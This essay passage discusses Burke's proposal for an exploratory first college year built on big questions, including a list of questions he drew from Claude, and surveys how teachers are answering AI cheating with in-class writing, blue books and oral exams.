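In Burke's larger proposal, which he counts among his "blue-sky fantasies", students would spend the first year of a four-year degree on the questions that "arise out of being alive", before anybody sorted them into disciplines. Some of these questions would never get an answer. The professor would know where people usually work on each one and could eventually point students there, without posing as an expert in all of them. At the end of the year, each student would pick the most interesting question and the most interesting approach to it, and study that more deeply.

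He suggests replacing Bloom's pyramid with an hourglass: "Start big, go narrow, go big again". The narrow part is the specialized major, which he would keep as the main substance of a degree. He hardly describes the second broad part, but presumably students would return to the big questions using their discipline's methods. He is also open to a month or a semester instead of a full year. A month would let a college test the idea without committing much to it.

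The first year also raises the grading problem again, because it's hard to see how a professor would grade an unanswered question. A reader commenting on Burke's (2009) post about grades praised Swarthmore for letting students take some classes pass-fail, which made exploratory choices feel less risky. Pass-fail grading might also suit an exploratory year.

Burke thinks Great Books courses, such as those at St. John's, Columbia and Reed, only hide a lack of exploration, though they may sound like what he wants because students read famous old texts together and talk about how to live. He says they rest on a premise students may not question, that certain texts will open up the widest range of big questions for everybody. His example is the professor who believes Augustine's *Confessions* is perfectly clear to any young person today. Burke argues that this professor has to disregard everything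 in the book that is obscure to anyone outside Augustine's time, and has to treat one kind of young reader as universal. He grants that nobody can read everything, that students benefit from reading the same things, and that many centuries of earlier readers can help them, but he doesn't think these courses open up liberal education very much.

To show what he would do instead, Burke asked Claude for the ten most interesting questions to think and learn about. The list included "How should we live together?", "What is the nature of time and change?" and "How to distinguish truth from falsehood?" Burke thought they were good questions, though he could see ways they were "malformed, banal, or less important" than others. He then asked Claude to object to each one as a bad question, badly asked, and thought several replies could move a conversation along.

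Burke says it doesn't matter whether Claude's questions are exactly the right ones, because they are "good enough". A class can drop a question on the first morning if students persuade one another that it's a bad one, whereas a college-wide reading list is much harder to change. This difference is one answer to a defender of Great Books who might complain that Burke has swapped one canon for another, since a professor could also call Augustine "good enough". Burke also wants students to start with the question. He dislikes courses in which they dig through a text for an answer and only afterwards discover what the question was, which he compares to the supercomputer joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

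His fullest example is the question "What is consciousness?" Students normally have to major in philosophy, psychology, neurobiology or cognitive science before they get to discuss it seriously. In the first year Burke proposes, they could begin with whatever they thought. One might say "Who cares?", and another that plants have consciousness. A third might understand it best when reading a novel, and a fourth might call it the product of particular social relations at a particular time. A student could also ask what the word means without fear of looking stupid. A good teacher could move from the remark about plants to biology, from the one about novels to literature, and from the request for a definition to philosophy. By the end of the hour, students might have some idea of what several departments are for.

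Claude's part in this is small. It supplies a list and some objections, both of which an experienced teacher could write quickly, and the teacher still has to run the conversation.

### Time, knowledge and money

The first difficulty Burke acknowledges comes from constructivist teaching itself, in which students learn by experience and inquiry rather than simply receiving content from teachers. He thinks this kind of learning is extremely hard for people who don't already know a fair amount, unless they have many years and a great deal of attention from an expert. Apprentices spend years on dull basic tasks before a master lets them experiment with expensive materials or dangerous machines. Nobody teaches brain surgery by letting beginners experiment on patients, because without the vocabulary to describe a brain and what can go wrong with it, they would need decades of trial and error.

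Hands-on learning also doesn't suit everybody. Burke writes that most people thrown into the deep end of a pool will swim to safety, but some will resent it so much that they never get in the water again. He sees laboratory classes as a reasonable compromise because they add a bit of hands-on experience to other ways of learning.

If students can't explore well until they know a good deal, the first year seems the worst time to have them do it. Burke's answer appears to be that his opening questions need less preparation than surgery does, since any 18-year-old could at least begin to say something about them with a skilled teacher's help. That's probably true in the first week, but by the tenth, a class that has read nothing about consciousness may be repeating the same points. Burke doesn't say how much reading he would bring in or when.

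College also has to compress time. Young people need to benefit from what many generations have learned without repeating all that history themselves, and nobody will put up with a system that makes them study for ten years or more. The alternative is to spread education over a whole life, ideally with a personal mentor like "a professorial version of Jiminy Cricket". Burke considers this impractical with human teachers and impossible with language models, now or in any short-term future he can imagine.

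He wrote that between 2025 and May 2026, and the models have improved a good deal since. Many students already use them somewhat like tutors. According to WHYY's *How to combat AI in college classrooms*, 80% of students use AI to help with coursework, and some say they have chatbots quiz them or brainstorm with them. It's less clear that they learn more this way. The undergraduates in Barcaui's trial remembered less after studying with ChatGPT, though a program designed for teaching might do better than a general chatbot. A New York University administrator writes in an essay on the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) site that students have used ChatGPT in both engaged and lazy ways since its launch, and that the problem is that teachers don't know how to persuade them to choose the engaged ones.

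None of this shows whether AI could be a mentor for life, since ChatGPT is only four years old. "Not possible" now looks too strong for a technology that changes this fast. But the mentor Burke describes would guide people through one experience after another, presumably including some they would rather avoid. A student who uses AI to get out of reading a book may not want that kind of help.

Burke says his methods also need a very small class and a curriculum with relatively little scaffolding, where later courses don't depend on set content from earlier ones. A history seminar on cities can turn to architecture or disease without leaving students unprepared for next term's seminar, but a calculus course can't skip integration to follow the class's interest in infinity. So his methods would be hard to use in much of science and engineering, even at a small college, unless the department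 limited them to a course that no other course depends on.

When he has suggested such ideas before, the few people "polite enough to pretend to take me seriously" have objected that too few professors could teach this way, and that the course would be an absurd luxury at current college prices in a society that measures everything by return on investment. He doesn't really rebut either objection. WHYY also questions whether oral exams and the Socratic method are feasible at large universities. Class size matters for inventive written work too. Daily Nous' *Teaching Humanities in the AI Era* describes an assignment by a teacher named Burnett, whose students talked to a chatbot about the history of attention and edited the conversation down to four pages. Burnett called reading the results the most profound experience of his teaching career, but a teacher with several hundred to read would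 probably find it less rewarding.

Still, Burke may be a little too restrictive when he says such strategies are readily available only at institutions like his own, because large public universities have small classes too. Catherine Hartmann, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wyoming, gives each student in her honours seminar a 30-minute oral exam in her office, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by TaxProf Blog (2025). A state university could probably offer Burke's first year to its honours students as well, but offering it to everyone else there would be much harder.

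### Back to the exam room

Most colleges are more likely to choose supervised writing, which needs no new curriculum. In December 2024, Leiter (2024), in *Moving from at-home writing assignments to in-class writing assignments*, asked readers of his philosophy blog who teach undergraduates whether worry about AI cheating had made them switch to in-class writing. Of the 658 who voted, 47% had already switched, 36% were thinking about it and 17% had not. Teachers with a cheating problem were probably more likely to vote, so the true share then may have been lower. But other reports also suggest a move away from at-home writing. Gans, in *Blue books are a bad idea*, quotes the NYU technology scholar Clay Shirky on a Wall Street Journal report of booming sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students write exams by hand. In September 2025, Belcher (2025), in *10 Ways AI Is Ruining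 Your Students’ Writing*, wrote that many humanities professors were giving up on assigning papers. By March 2026, oral exams were also spreading. Gecker (2026) describes an "oral defense" in Chris Schaffer's biomedical engineering class at Cornell, with no laptop, pen or paper.

Some teachers switch to in-person assessment for the sake of their staff and their more serious students. The statistician Daniela Witten correctly thought that cheating was nothing new, but she now says she underestimated its scale. A student who searched an online forum for an answer at least learned something, while one who uploads the homework to ChatGPT avoids both the work and the learning. She also thinks it unfair to ask teaching assistants to make sense of "60 pages of drivel", so her next course will have only in-person assessment.

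The change can even improve a course. In *Beating AI in the Classroom*, Bell describes replacing a seminar's short paper with three blue-book exercises. The students disliked the implied lack of trust, but they had to review what they had read and discussed, and discussion improved in the following weeks. One teacher who commented on Leiter's poll was amazed at how much better introductory students wrote in class, including those who hadn't been cheating, and guessed that writing more slowly helped. These are individual teachers' impressions, but they suggest that in-class writing and Burke's live discussion can support each other.

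Supervision guarantees less than it seems to, however. Teachers often hand out five essay questions in advance and set one of them on the day, so that students have to prepare all five. The Kansas Press Association's *In my Kansas college courses, writing feels like a digital zombie footrace* (2025) points out that students can now get AI answers to all five and memorize them without opening the book. Shirky defends blue books by arguing that learning is a change in long-term memory. By that definition these students have learned something, possibly quite a lot, but they haven't made an argument. Surprise questions would fix this but would reward students who think fast.

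### What a student missed

In The Point's *Edu Ex Machina*, an undergraduate describes a semester in which all her professors tried to protect their courses from AI. A class on the history of AI replaced essays with quizzes and based grades on attendance. A history lecture course known for teaching writing swapped its final paper for a proctored exam, and her religion course shortened its assignments. For the first time in college, she felt that her professors were scared of her.

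She acknowledges that students use AI heavily, and she used ChatGPT herself to deal with her landlord. She complains that nobody asked her to develop a thought for more than a couple of hours at a time. Her arguments became shallower as she learned she could get away with serious lapses in reasoning. She was writing vaguely suitable summaries of the assigned texts, and she noticed that they had begun to resemble AI's work. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, she suggests that much of the thinking happens in the writing, so a class that removes the writing loses that thinking too.

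Burke's emphasis on discussion doesn't meet this objection by itself. Her courses had plenty of discussion, and she says it didn't make up for the lost projects. A conversation moves on after a few minutes, and a student with a weak argument can let somebody else talk. A small class doesn't keep AI out either. A friend of hers watched a first-year student in a class of seven read out an AI-written contribution. A teacher as Socratic as Burke would presumably have asked a follow-up question, but that would only show that the student hadn't thought about the subject yet.

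Burke wants to keep student writing, so her complaint applies more to quiz-and-exam courses than to his plan. He doesn't say whether any of the writing would be long, though his first year seems to need some that is. One of Leiter's commenters quotes the philosopher Lily Abadal, who argues that big questions deserve months of thought and don't suit "a thirty minute dash". She would have students choose one problem and work on it all semester, in class and at home. This fits Burke's plan well, because a student who had spent four months on consciousness would have a much better basis for choosing a major than one who had only enjoyed talking about it.

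The teacher would still need to know who had done the work. The scheme in Inframethodology's *Prompts and Conditions* has students write eight essays, four at home and four under supervision on computers without internet. The teacher grades all eight, but only the supervised ones count. Students who have AI write the home essays gain no marks and lose the practice. Students still get feedback on the work they do at home, though their grade still depends on what they can write in one sitting.

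An interview would protect a long project better. In *Academia & MAMLMs*, the economist DeLong (2025) would end a course with a ten-minute oral exam on each student's final project, covering how the student found a question, researched it and reached an answer, and whether the software helped. Later that year DeLong (2025) backed having students write an essay outside class and then come in to talk about it, reasoning that they will have AI available all their lives and need to get good at using it. A student could have a chatbot explain the essay before the interview, but anyone who can then defend it for ten minutes has learned a fair amount.

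He estimates that the ten-minute exams would take about 20 extra hours for a class of 60, including preparation and scheduling. For a professor who spends 160 hours a term on the course, that is an eighth more work. At the same rate, a seminar of 12 would need four hours. The class of 750 that Burke complains about would need 250, more than the professor now spends on the whole course.
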